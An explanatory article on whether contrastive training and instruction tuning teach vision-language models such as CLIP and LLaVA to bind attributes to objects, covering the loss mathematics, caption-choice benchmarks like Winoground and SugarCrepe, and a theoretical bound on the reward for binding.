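# Contrastive training, instruction tuning and compositional reasoning in vision-language models

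## Contrastive training, instruction tuning and the claim about them

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. People use these models to search photo collections by description, sort pictures into categories, write captions and answer questions about a chart or a street scene. Nearly all of them learn from images paired with text, which is either the caption that accompanied the image on the web or a question with an example answer. Researchers call training that makes an image and its text correspond "alignment", which is different from aligning an AI system with human values.

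A dual encoder is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two vectors is the score for the image-text pair. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. A multimodal language model is a language model that also receives image features and writes its answer as text. The standard open example is LLaVA, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia University built in 2023. It takes its image features from CLIP.

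Critics argue that training on image-text pairs mostly produces perceptual matching, in which the model judges that an image and a text correspond because the same things appear in both, without using how those things are related. The argument about dual encoders goes back to *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). *Visual Compositional Tuning* (Wu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the simple questions used to train multimodal language models. Both criticisms depend on details of the training.

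### How a dual encoder learns

CLIP's image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its text encoder is a transformer with 63 million parameters. Each encoder outputs one vector for the whole picture or the whole caption. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. The two networks exchange nothing before that dot product, so the score can reflect which of a car and a dog is red only if the two vectors already encode it.

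Contrastive training adjusts both networks so that a true image-caption pair scores higher than the mismatched pairs in the same batch, the set of examples that the computer processes in one step. In the version that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used for CLIP, the loss for image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

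Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and its true caption. The sum in the denominator runs over every caption in the batch, including the true one. The fraction, known as a softmax, is the probability that the model gives to the true caption out of all $N$, and the loss falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns it during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues keep it from going below 0.01, so the cosines are never multiplied by more than 100. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and the final loss is the average of the two.

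CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so it had to match each image to its own caption among 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues collected the 400 million training pairs from the web.

CLIP's developers chose the contrastive loss because it made learning faster. Their first model predicted each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained, ignoring their order. Replacing this prediction with the contrastive loss, while still ignoring word order, made learning another four times as efficient. Both comparisons measured how well the models recognised single objects. The final CLIP model has a transformer text encoder that receives the words in order, but researchers dispute whether training with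 the contrastive loss makes it use that order.

### A red car, a blue dog and a swapped caption

A small batch shows where the dispute comes from. It includes a photograph of a red car and a blue dog, its own caption, and three unrelated captions from other photographs. The scaled scores below are cosines divided by the temperature.

| Caption | Scaled score | Exponential of the score |
|---|---|---|
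| "a red car and a blue dog" (true) | 10 | 22,026 |
| unrelated caption A | 4 | 55 |
| unrelated caption B | 3 | 20 |
| unrelated caption C | 2 | 7 |
| "a blue car and a red dog" (added later) | 10 | 22,026 |

With only the first four captions in the batch, the true one gets a probability of 22,026 / (22,026 + 82), or 0.996. The loss is about 0.004, so further training on this batch can improve almost nothing.

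The fifth caption is a swap, with the same words as the true caption but the colours attached to the other objects. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) uses the same two captions and defines a swap as an exchange of attributes between two objects that leaves the collection of words unchanged. Swaps are a kind of hard negative, a wrong caption or image that differs only slightly from the right one. "A red car and a blue cat" would also be a hard negative, but a model could reject it by noticing that the photograph contains no cat, whereas a swap names only objects that are in the photograph.

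Suppose the model shows bag-of-words behaviour, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally (2025)* defines as a tendency to treat an image or a text as an unordered set of concepts. The true caption and the swap then produce the same vector, so both score 10. Adding the swap to the batch lowers the probability of the true caption to 22,026 / 44,135, just under one half, and raises the loss from near zero to about 0.695, although the model itself has not changed.

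A second model that does keep track of the colours gives the swap a score of 7. Its loss on the five captions is about 0.052, compared with 0.695 for the bag-of-words model. On the four original captions, the two models have exactly the same loss, because none of those captions tests the difference. Adding the swap also changes the adjustments that training makes. The loss pushes down the scaled score of each wrong caption with a strength equal to the probability that the softmax gives it. For the bag-of-words model, the largest push in the original batch is 0.0025, on caption A. When the swap is added, the push on it is 0.499, about two hundred times as strong.

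In a real batch with 32,767 wrong captions, the true caption needs a lead of about 16 in scaled score to reach a loss of 0.004, where a lead of 6 to 8 was enough above, but a swap that tied with the true caption would still add about 0.69. An invented swap has no photograph of its own, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who added such captions to CLIP's batches, count it only in the direction from image to caption, which halves its effect on the averaged loss. The deciding factor is how often anything like a swap turns up among captions drawn at random from the web. Lo proves that the total reduction in loss from getting the colours right shrinks along with that frequency.

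### How a multimodal language model learns

LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), connects CLIP's image encoder, with its weights frozen, to Vicuna, an open chat model. It uses the encoder's features for each patch of the image instead of the single summary vector that CLIP uses for scoring. A trainable matrix $W$ converts each patch's features into a vector of the size that Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna then processes these vectors as if they were extra words before or after the question.

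Training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-caption pairs, each turned into a request to describe the image briefly, and adjusted only $W$. The second stage is instruction tuning proper: supervised training on images with questions or instructions and their model answers. It adjusted both $W$ and the language model on 158,000 examples. Both stages maximise the likelihood of the answer, which amounts to minimising the next-token loss

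$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The answer has $L$ tokens, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of them, and $x_{<i}$ denotes the answer tokens before it. $X_v$ is the image, $X_q$ is the question with any earlier turns of the conversation, and $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss grows as the probability of the correct token falls. The sum includes only answer tokens, so the image and the question affect the loss only through the model's predictions of those tokens.

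The contrastive loss compares a true caption with the other captions in the batch, whereas the instruction-tuning loss compares the correct word with every other word the model could have written. Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the car?" about the same photograph, and it detects red, blue, a car and a dog but not which colour goes with which object. With nothing else to go on, it splits its probability evenly between "red" and "blue", and its loss on that word is log 2, about 0.693. The loss therefore penalises this failure without anyone having to write a caption with the colours swapped.

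If the car stood alone in the picture, the model could answer "red" without matching colours to objects, because no other colour would be available. It would also have less need to match them if it relied on ordinary knowledge, since text about blue dogs is rare and it could settle on a red car without consulting the arrangement of the picture. Both are shortcuts that satisfy the training loss without the ability the designers wanted. What instruction tuning rewards therefore depends heavily on the questions and the pictures paired with them.

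GPT-4 wrote the original LLaVA questions without seeing the images, since at that point it worked from text alone. Liu and colleagues gave it human-written captions and the coordinates of the objects in each image, and it produced 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples labelled "complex reasoning". Almost half the set is therefore labelled as reasoning data. In the reasoning sample they print, the question is what challenges the people in the picture face, and the answer is that they must fit a lot of luggage into a car. One of the captions given to GPT-4 already described people trying to fit all their luggage in an SUV. One sample cannot characterise all 77,000, but it shows that an answer can look like reasoning about an image while following closely from its caption.

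Later systems have kept much of this recipe. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 70 image encoders, each paired with three language models, by training all 210 combinations in the same two stages. The second stage uses LLaVA-665K, the larger instruction set that accompanied the next version of LLaVA. Full-scale pipelines have grown longer. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model whose supervised stage uses 16.81 billion tokens, about 3% of them from the LLaVA set. A brief stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model is trained on rewards for its outputs instead of imitating example answers.

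According to Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, most multimodal models still use an image encoder trained separately beforehand, often contrastively, but the encoder of the recent Kimi K3 was trained from scratch together with the language model, and some other models have no separate encoder. An argument about contrastive training therefore applies to many current systems but not all.

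### Two abilities under one name

The literature uses "compositional reasoning" for two abilities that can come apart.

Binding means linking each property or role to the right object, such as red to the car and blue to the dog. Yuksekgonul and colleagues test the binding of roles by checking whether a model can tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define binding formally in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They describe a scene with a feature code $F$, which records which features are present (red, blue, car, dog), and an object code $O$, which records which combinations of features are present (red car, blue dog). If $Z$ is a model's internal representation of the image, its binding information is $I(O;Z)$, the number of bits that $Z$ carries about the object code. Subtracting $I(F;Z)$, the bits it carries about the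 features, leaves only the information about how the features are paired.

In the running example, the feature list is compatible with two scenes, the real one and the swapped one. If both are equally likely, the pairing carries exactly one bit of information, which is log 2, or 0.693, in the natural logarithms used for the loss. This figure appeared twice above because the model lacked that bit in both cases. The contrastive loss rose by almost exactly 0.693 when the swap entered the batch, and the bag-of-words model's loss on the question about the car's colour was also 0.693.

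Multi-step reasoning means answering a question by chaining several operations. Wu and colleagues give the example "What color is the object on the left side of the car?", which requires finding the car, looking to its left and naming a colour. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than a hundred studies, defines compositional visual reasoning as working through a sequence of intermediate steps between the question and the answer, where a step may identify an object, infer an attribute or work out a relation. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) gives the harder example of judging whether a pedestrian is closer to the stop sign or to the crosswalk. The model must locate three things, estimate two distances and compare them.

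Most of the evidence in the dispute concerns binding. *Where Does Composition Break* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) examines compositional reasoning in 15 models by testing whether they pick the true caption over altered ones. Even the multimodal language models among the 15 are tested this way, by answering yes or no to whether the image shows what a caption describes. Kwon and Min (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, likewise use the term to mean grasping structured relations between words and what they depict. Yet people often draw conclusions about step-by-step reasoning, as when Amjith attributes much of the success of current models to direct pattern recognition.

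Poor binding predicts trouble with multi-step reasoning more reliably than good binding predicts success. A model that cannot identify which object is to the left of the car will have trouble with any longer question that includes that step, but a model that gets each relation right may still miscount or compare the wrong two distances. Claims about reasoning in steps are mainly about multimodal language models, because a dual encoder outputs a score and cannot write down intermediate results. Findings on CLIP apply to multimodal language models only through the image encoder they may have inherited from it.

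### The argument as four premises

Laid out in full, the case against training on pairs needs four premises, and each can fail while the others stand.

1. The training objectives reward composition very little.
2. Models therefore fail to learn it.
3. Instruction tuning continues the pattern, because its questions are mostly simple.
4. The main cause of the failure is the training signal, and not the data, the architecture, the scoring rule or weak perception.

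The claim that contrastive objectives reward composition very little comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who support it with an experiment on retrieval, the task of matching images with their captions. They took two standard test sets, of 5,000 and 1,000 photographs, and scrambled the words in every caption. In other runs they cut the images into rows, columns or nine tiles and shuffled the pieces. Most models lost only a little accuracy. Since contrastive training optimises for retrieval, Yuksekgonul and colleagues infer that a model can also reach a low contrastive loss without using order, and that ignoring order is a valid shortcut. The inference is reasonable, but it extends results from small test sets to a web-scale training set, and they present their explanation of the cause as a hypothesis.

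A small reward for learning composition does not by itself mean that models fail to learn it. Lo points out that a scorer of unlimited capacity would bind correctly if it drove the contrastive loss to its true minimum. Whether real training gets that far has to be measured. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured it with their own benchmark, ARO, on which several models scored close to chance.

The claim about simple questions comes from Wu and colleagues, who list ten basic visual skills, including recognising objects, naming colours, counting and locating one thing relative to another, and count how many of them a question requires. In LLaVA-665K, questions that need two skills or fewer are over-represented. Their remedy, a recipe named COMPACT, generates questions that combine more skills. *SVIT (2023)*, which introduced a set of 4.2 million instruction examples, had already reported that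 most public instruction data consisted of short questions and answers about visual perception.

This count does not measure binding. Wu and colleagues would class "What color is the car?" as a simple question because it needs only two skills, object recognition and colour. But if the photograph shows a red car beside a blue dog, the question also requires binding. The shortage of questions that need many skills is good evidence that instruction tuning gives little practice in multi-step reasoning, but weaker evidence that it gives little practice in binding.

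The claim about the main cause is the most ambitious of the four, and it goes further than Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. They wrote that models can do without order information "unless the datasets are carefully designed", which attributes the problem to both the loss and the data. The two are hard to separate because, in the example of the red car and the blue dog, the same formula gave 0.004 or 0.695 depending on which captions were in the batch. The claim is easier to test if "training signal" means the loss together with the alternatives it compares, and "the data" means what the captions and answers contain, including whether they mention relations and describe them correctly.

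The other explanations also have defenders. Lo blames both the incentive in the loss and the way a single vector encodes structure, which is partly a matter of architecture. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models (2026)* points to the scoring rule, since comparing one global vector for the image with one for the text may lose the match between particular regions and words. Ke and colleagues and Amjith, whose subject is multi-step reasoning, fault models that go straight from the image and question to an answer without intermediate steps. This limit could persist whatever pairs the model was trained on. Weak perception could also explain failures, because a model that misreads a small sign in the background will get the relation wrong even if its reasoning is sound. Amjith instead hypothesizes that the 3-billion-parameter model in that study perceives well enough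 but cannot break questions down.

Brown and colleagues recently trained multimodal language models from scratch, some with an image encoder that had first undergone contrastive training and others with an encoder that learned only alongside the language model. Given the same total computation, the two kinds did about equally well on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks. This is some evidence that contrastive training does not leave a lasting handicap, but it is not decisive. The contrastive encoders kept learning during the later training and could have lost earlier weaknesses then, and an average over benchmarks on charts, general knowledge and everyday scenes could hide a difference in binding.

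## Tests that ask a model to choose between two captions

Most of the evidence on binding comes from tests in which a model scores two captions for the same photograph, one true and one slightly altered. The model is correct if it gives the true caption the higher score. For the photograph of the red car and the blue dog, the altered caption might be "a blue car and a red dog". Guessing is right half the time, so accuracy above 50% over thousands of pairs indicates how often the altered detail affects the model's score in the right direction.

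### Reading a score from each kind of model

With a dual encoder, the score for each caption is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings. BLIP, an older model that can process an image and a text together in one network, has a small classifier trained to judge whether the two match, and testers use its output as the score.

A multimodal language model has no built-in matching score, so testers have to construct one. Gandhi and colleagues turn each caption into a yes-or-no question and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the score. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) describes a method that lists all the candidate captions in one prompt and repeats the test with differently worded instructions. The model can then compare the captions, so it could pick the most natural sentence without using the picture. When a multimodal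 language model beats CLIP on the same pairs, the difference therefore reflects the scoring method as well as the training and architecture.

### Winoground and ARO

For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts in vision and language wrote 400 test items by hand. Each item has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, for example a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. The text score counts an item as correct if the model picks the right caption for both photographs, and the image score does so if it picks the right photograph for both captions. Random guessing scores 25% on each. The group score requires all four choices to be right, so both true pairings must outscore both false ones. Four random scores meet this condition in 4 of their 24 possible orderings, or 16.7% of the time.

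CLIP's text, image and group scores were 30.75%, 10.50% and 8.00%, while crowd workers scored 89.50%, 88.50% and 85.50%. No model that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the image or group score. Scores that far below chance usually mean that a model ranked the same photograph higher for both captions. This was most obvious in items whose two photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, where CLIP's group score was 0%.

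Winoground is small, and some of its items test more than binding. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) identifies items that need non-literal interpretation and others that depend on symbolic pictures such as children's drawings. Even the crowd workers got a group score of only 41% on the non-literal items. Newer dual encoders have improved only slightly. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.25%, still below chance, for the largest version of SigLIP 2, a dual encoder from Google.

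Yuksekgonul and colleagues made ARO large enough to measure particular failures separately. They built 23,937 tests of relations and 28,748 tests of attributes from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images that people have annotated with objects, properties and relations. They cropped each image to the smallest box that contained both objects in the caption. The wrong caption always swaps parts of the correct one, as in "the open cat and the crouched door" for a crouched cat and an open door.

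CLIP scored 62% on attributes, where chance is 50%. It scored 56% on spatial relations such as "behind" and 61% on verb relations such as "eating". BLIP scored 88% on attributes and 66% on spatial relations but only 56% on verbs, so a model can be good at matching properties to objects and still poor at identifying who does what to whom.

Flava, a model trained with several objectives at once, scored 73% on attributes and 25% on relations. Bag-of-words behaviour alone does not explain the relations score, because a model that ignored word order would score near 50%. Flava gave the swapped caption the higher score in three cases out of four, so word order did affect its scores, usually in the wrong direction.

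### Tests that a model can pass without the image

ARO also has two subsets on word order, which use captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two standard sets of captioned photographs. The model must pick the original caption from a set of five, where the other four are scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. One original is "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair", and one of its scrambled versions is "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". Anyone who knows English can pick the right one without looking at the photograph.

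Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, measured how far this problem extends. They had two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, choose the better-sounding caption. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO's, these models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models. The problem affects grammatical captions as well as scrambled ones. For example, a plausibility model can reject "The grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture.

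The true caption is nearly always the more natural one, which can raise a model's score but is unlikely to lower it. This bias therefore doesn't explain CLIP's failures on ARO, where it chose a scrambled caption over the original in more than half of the COCO cases, even though grammar alone would have ruled the scrambled ones out. High scores are less trustworthy, and so are the gains that researchers reported after training models on similar altered captions. Hsieh and colleagues found that such gains shrank sharply on a test that reduced this bias.

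Winoground does not have this weakness. A model that ignores the images gives each caption the same score for both photographs, so it picks the same caption for both and gets a text score of zero.

Hsieh and colleagues built the cleaner test, SugarCrepe, in three steps:

1. They had ChatGPT write the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. For "a woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older rules had produced a fence standing behind a woman and looking at an elephant. ChatGPT's version has an elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman.
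2. People removed any rewritten caption that happened to be true of the photograph.
3. For each remaining pair, they computed how much better the true caption looked than the false one to each of the two text-only models. They then discarded pairs until every advantage for the true caption was balanced by an equal advantage for the false one elsewhere in the set.

After the third step, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%.

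The final set has 7,512 caption pairs built on COCO photographs. It separates swaps from two easier kinds of wrong caption, those that replace an object, attribute or relation and those that add something not in the picture. CLIP's score on swaps fell from 71.6% under the older rules to 63.3%, while its score on replacements rose from 75.7% to 80.8%. A CLIP-type model with 17 times as many parameters, trained on five times as many image-text pairs, scored only slightly higher than the original on swapped objects (62.2% against 61.4%) but did better on swapped attributes (74.9% against 64.0%).

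The fix was incomplete. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 benchmarks of this kind in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. For SugarCrepe, they trained a small language model on web captions without their images, then on COCO captions, and had it choose the more probable caption in each pair. The table compares its accuracy with CLIP's and with that of the human testers in Hsieh and colleagues' study.

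| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP | Caption-only model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| object replaced | 90.9% | 71.1% | 100% |
| attribute replaced | 80.0% | 74.8% | 99% |
| relation replaced | 69.2% | 81.7% | 97% |
| objects swapped | 61.4% | 72.4% | 99% |
| attributes swapped | 64.0% | 78.8% | 100% |
| object added | 77.2% | 98.1% | 99% |
| attribute added | 68.2% | 99.2% | 99% |

The caption-only model beats CLIP on five of the seven types, including both kinds of swap, and averages 82.3% against CLIP's 72.9%. One cause is length, because an added object makes a caption longer and each extra word lowers the total probability that a language model gives it. When LLaMA chose the caption with the higher total probability, using the text alone, it was right on 92% of the added-object pairs. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the probability by the number of words, its accuracy fell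 to 16%. Another cause is that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a model familiar with COCO's style can use it to tell them apart.

Even when caption pairs are balanced against one text-only model, another can still often pick the true caption. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used as a filter scored 52.7% in Udandarao and colleagues' test, but two closely related models scored about 68%, and a different language model, Flan-T5, scored 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking the true and false captions from the same source and requiring a model to match several captions with several images at once, as Winoground does.

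### Adding a paraphrase

A model can also pass by favouring particular wording. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a second true caption with the same meaning in different words, and the model must score both true captions above the wrong one. One photograph has the true captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and the wrong caption is "A tractor and two boats far from the water". The wrong caption shares more words with the first true caption than the second true caption does. The set has 4,757 items. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two human experts checked them.

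CLIP scored 65.0% on swapped attributes and 59.2% on swapped objects in SugarCrepe, but 45.2% on both in SugarCrepe++. Much of that drop comes from the harder format. In SugarCrepe++, a model must rank the wrong caption last of three, so chance is 33% instead of 50%. CLIP is about 12 points above chance on both kinds of swap in SugarCrepe++, compared with 15 points for attributes and 9 for objects in SugarCrepe.

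The change in ranking between SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++ is more informative. ALBEF, a model trained with several objectives, beat CLIP on SugarCrepe's swapped objects by 63.2% to 59.2%. On SugarCrepe++ it scored 28.9%, below chance and well behind CLIP. X-VLM also went from ahead of CLIP to behind it, while BLIP stayed ahead on both tests. ALBEF's advantage disappeared when one of the true captions was reworded, so it did not depend on reliably understanding the captions. Humans scored between 97% and 100% on all types.

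### Synthetic scenes with two or three colours

Tests built from existing photographs can only include scenes that someone has photographed. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, generate their images instead. They choose two or three objects and give each a colour, or place them over, under, to the left or to the right of one another. An image generator then draws the scene, either on a plain white background or in a realistic setting. An object detector checks that the right objects are present, and Gemma-3-12B, a multimodal language model, checks the colours and positions by answering questions such as "What color is the monitor?" The final set has 175,221 images. Only about 3% of the white-background scenes with three coloured objects passed these checks, so the set favours scenes that are easy for the generator to draw.

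Sbrolli and colleagues tested 20 dual encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families. On images of two coloured objects against a white background, the models chose the true caption over one with the colours swapped in 55% to 74% of cases, where chance is 50%. With three objects there are five wrong ways to assign the colours, so chance is 16.7%, and the models scored between 14% and 19%. The models do recognise colours, and the largest SigLIP 2 model identified the colour of a single object in 92% of cases when choosing among all the colours in the vocabulary. A text-only language model scored almost exactly at chance, with 51% on the two-object swaps and 17% on the three-object ones, so the captions' wording did not reveal the answer. These results are the clearest evidence that dual encoders fail specifically at binding colours to objects.

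A second version of the test lets the wrong captions repeat objects and colours. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, they include "a red cube and a red sphere" and every other combination of the same objects and colours. With two objects, chance is 6.3%, and the 20 models scored between 31% and 54% on white backgrounds. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that the models have a weakness beyond bag-of-words behaviour, since a model that only listed the picture's contents would rule out "a red cube and a red sphere" because it leaves out blue.

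The lower scores on the repetition test do not establish this by themselves, because that test includes the swaps as well as many other wrong captions, so a model cannot do better on it than on the swap test. The types of error are more useful evidence. With two objects, swapped colours accounted for 47% of the errors, and captions with a repeated object or colour accounted for the rest. By the paper's counting rule, there are only two swaps but 12 captions with repetition. Sbrolli and colleagues are right that repetition causes errors, but each swap attracted about five times as many errors as each caption with a repetition, so confusing which colour goes with which object remains the larger problem.

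On swaps against white backgrounds, the three multimodal language models tested scored 88% to 90% with two coloured objects and 83% to 90% with three, while the dual encoders were at chance. The language models still did poorly on repetition with three objects, where there are hundreds of wrong captions. They scored between 32% and 40%, while people choosing from a shortened list of 50 captions scored 96%. Gemma's results need some caution because it had also vetted the images, and scenes whose colours it misread were left out of the test.

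Sbrolli and colleagues compared matched scenes and found that realistic settings raised the largest SigLIP 2 model's score from 61% to 75% on swapped positions but lowered it from 72% to 69% on swapped colours. They attribute the drop to the extra colours in a cluttered background.

### Adding a wrong detail

In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added false details to captions instead of swapping their parts. They started with a short, true description of one object in a COCO photograph and added one plausible but wrong statement. If a picture shows elephants near a log, for example, the longer caption places them away from it. Because the longer caption is false, it should score lower than the short one.

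CLIP usually scored a short true description lower than the same description with a false detail added. In 1,437 hand-checked comparisons, it preferred the short true description only 34.0% of the time, and only 27.8% when the added detail was a relation. An earlier version of the study, with 25,606 automatically built comparisons, gave similar figures of 40.6% and 32.9%. In that version, CLIP did about as well as chance (52.9%) when the false detail was another object. SigLIP 2 reached 69.9% on false objects but only 45.2% on false relations.

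Models do worse on relations partly because of how the captions are built. A caption with a false relation usually adds a second object that is in the photograph and misstates only how the two objects are related. If a model's score rises with each matching object, adding "log" to a caption about elephants will raise the score even when the caption is wrong about where the elephants are.

Dual encoders learn from whole captions, so a bare noun phrase may also score low because it describes so little of the picture. SugarCrepe offers a rough comparison, because it adds the false object to a full caption, and CLIP still scored the true version higher 77% of the time. The half-truths result therefore probably combines a failure to check relations with a tendency to score fuller descriptions higher. Either effect would matter to someone using CLIP to search photographs, because a more detailed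 query would return high-scoring matches even when some of the details are wrong.

### One primitive at a time

None of these tests shows whether a model missed the altered detail because it cannot recognise it or because the rest of the caption interfered. In September 2026 Gandhi and colleagues published a test designed to separate these causes. They call each object, attribute or relation in a caption a primitive, and paired 24,600 full captions with 152,000 short statements about one primitive each. If the full caption mentions a dark brown sofa in a living room, the short statements include "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a dark brown sofa". The same alteration, such as changing "sofa" to "chair", then produces a wrong version of both the full caption and the short statement.

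A model's recognition score is its accuracy on the short statements. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy that it loses on the full captions:

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on full captions}}{\text{accuracy on single primitives}}$$

CLIP had a recognition score of 69.5% and a gap of 2.3%, so its accuracy on full captions was about 68%. Chance is 50% for both recognition and full captions. Four recent multimodal language models had recognition scores between 86% and 90% and gaps between 0.2% and 1.8%. On these figures, most of CLIP's errors come from misjudging single primitives, and full captions add few more.

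That result is consistent with the evidence on binding, because the test contains no swaps. Every wrong caption replaces a primitive with something new, and Gandhi and colleagues removed replacements that were already in the scene. A model that only listed the contents of a picture could therefore do well on both full captions and short statements. The integration gap measures how much the surrounding words interfere with noticing a wrong word, which is a different ability from matching an attribute to its object, such as red to the car.

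They also tested what makes longer captions harder by estimating how accuracy changes as a caption gains objects, attributes or relations. Each of the 82,000 questions offers one true caption and four altered ones, so chance is 20%. Accuracy on attributes fell mainly as captions gained more attributes, and accuracy on objects fell mainly as they gained more objects. Adding a different type of element usually made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The multimodal language models handled extra objects better but still lost accuracy as attributes accumulated. Similarly, Sbrolli and colleagues found that dual encoders that did fairly well with two colours fell to chance with three.

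Gandhi and colleagues balanced their caption pairs against three text-only models so that the wording would not give away the answers, and those models then scored at about chance. A different language model might still find clues in the pairs, given what Udandarao and colleagues found in SugarCrepe. Gandhi and colleagues also note that their captions are synthetic and may not be representative of real ones.

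### Where a choice between captions stops being informative

A well-controlled caption test can show that a failure exists and how large it is, but not what causes it. Dual encoders score at chance on three colours, where people score near 97%, yet the models recognise the same colours on single objects. The result would be the same if the image vector didn't encode which colour goes with which object, if the text vector didn't, or if both did but the cosine failed to use it. Gandhi and colleagues say their framework does not fully isolate the mechanisms behind the failures.

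Sbrolli and colleagues found that SigLIP models generally beat CLIP models on their tests, but this does not settle the cause either. The best models were trained with a different loss, which treats each image-caption pair separately, and on a different dataset, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of each. Separating the two effects would require training models that differ in only one of these respects.

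These tests also reveal very little about multi-step reasoning. To reject "a blue car and a red dog", a model needs to check the colour of only one object. A single check can also be enough to reject a caption with a dozen primitives if only one of them is wrong. One could turn a multi-step question, such as whether a pedestrian is closer to the stop sign or to the crosswalk, into two captions. But a wrong choice would not show whether the model had misplaced the pedestrian, misjudged a distance or compared the distances incorrectly, and a guess would be right half the time.

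## Mathematical analyses of what the contrastive loss rewards

When a model prefers "a blue car and a red dog" for a photograph of a red car and a blue dog, one possible reason is that training barely rewarded it for telling the two captions apart. The contrastive loss is a formula, so one can calculate how much it falls when a scorer gets the colours right, whatever network computes the scores. Lo's calculation, published in August 2026, gives an upper limit on this reward that depends on how often swapped captions appear among the wrong ones.

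### A training step with one wrong caption

Lo's central quantity is the binding margin, the score of a photograph with its true caption minus its score with the swap:

$$M = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{t}_{\text{true}} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{t}_{\text{swap}}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector of the photograph, and $\mathbf{t}_{\text{true}}$ and $\mathbf{t}_{\text{swap}}$ are the vectors of the true caption and the swap. The model passes a swap test when $M$ is above zero.

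To calculate the reward for binding, Lo simplifies the training step so that each image has one wrong caption instead of thousands. With probability $\pi$, the swap rate, the wrong caption is the swap. Otherwise it is the caption of an independently chosen scene, which may use the same object and attribute words as the true caption by chance. The probability of such a match is the implicit collision rate, $\pi_{\text{impl}}$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the true caption's score minus the wrong caption's. If the scores are scaled, this equals CLIP's loss for a batch of two.

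The result also depends on two properties of the scorer. The separation $\Delta$ is the smallest lead that the true caption has over any caption with different words. The within-class spread $R$ is the largest difference in score, for one image, between captions with the same words. In the earlier batch of five captions, the true caption scored 10 and the highest-scoring unrelated one scored 4, so $\Delta$ was 6. The model that kept track of the colours gave the swap a score of 7, so its $R$ was 3.

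### How much a pairing-blind scorer loses

For any scorer $S$, Lo builds a pairing-blind version $\bar{S}$, which replaces each caption's score with the average over all captions that use the same words. It is a bag-of-words scorer by construction. Its loss exceeds the original's by at most

$$L(\bar{S}) - L(S) \le (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}}) \log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong caption separately. When the wrong caption has the same words as the true one, $\bar{S}$ gives both the same score and its loss is exactly log 2. The original scorer's loss cannot be negative, so $\bar{S}$'s loss exceeds it by at most log 2, and this case has probability at most $\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}}$. When the words differ, averaging moves each score by at most $R$, so a lead of $\Delta$ shrinks to no less than $\Delta - 2R$. The loss at that lead is below $e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$.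 Adding the two cases gives the bound.

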